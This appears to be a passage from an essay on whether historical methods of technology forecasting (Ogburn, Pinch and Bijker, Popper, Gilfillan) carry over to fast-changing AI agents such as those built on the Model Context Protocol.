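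Ogburn's method depended on a long delay between an invention and its effects. But most leading agents supported the Model Context Protocol little more than a year after its first release, and its maintainers rebuilt its core less than a year after that. Fye and colleagues found that longer-range forecasts are less accurate. If accuracy depends on the amount of change rather than the number of years, a two-year forecast about agents could be as difficult as a ten-year forecast about aircraft. Researchers could test this by scoring forecasts about agents made six, twelve and twenty-four months ahead.

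The sociology would also need adjusting. Pinch and Bijker explained designs by the problems that groups of people saw in them. If an AI system writes most of a shopping agent and chooses its default settings, the preferences it acquired in training may matter more than the company's engineers' views of what an agent should be. This could make some forecasts easier, because a researcher can ask that system to design a shopping agent a thousand times and count how often it includes a confirmation screen. The count would apply only to that model, and its successor might choose differently.

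Popper argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future discoveries in advance. An AI system that forecasts what the next generation of AI will invent faces the same difficulty. It can still forecast what an invention will be for, as Gilfillan did, or estimate how long people will take to accept it.

Past experience should remain most useful for forecasting designs that people outside the AI companies have to agree to, such as a method for proving that a customer authorised a purchase. The historical record offers much less support for forecasts about the agents these companies use for their own research, because few outsiders can refuse those agents and the company can change how they work without asking a customer.
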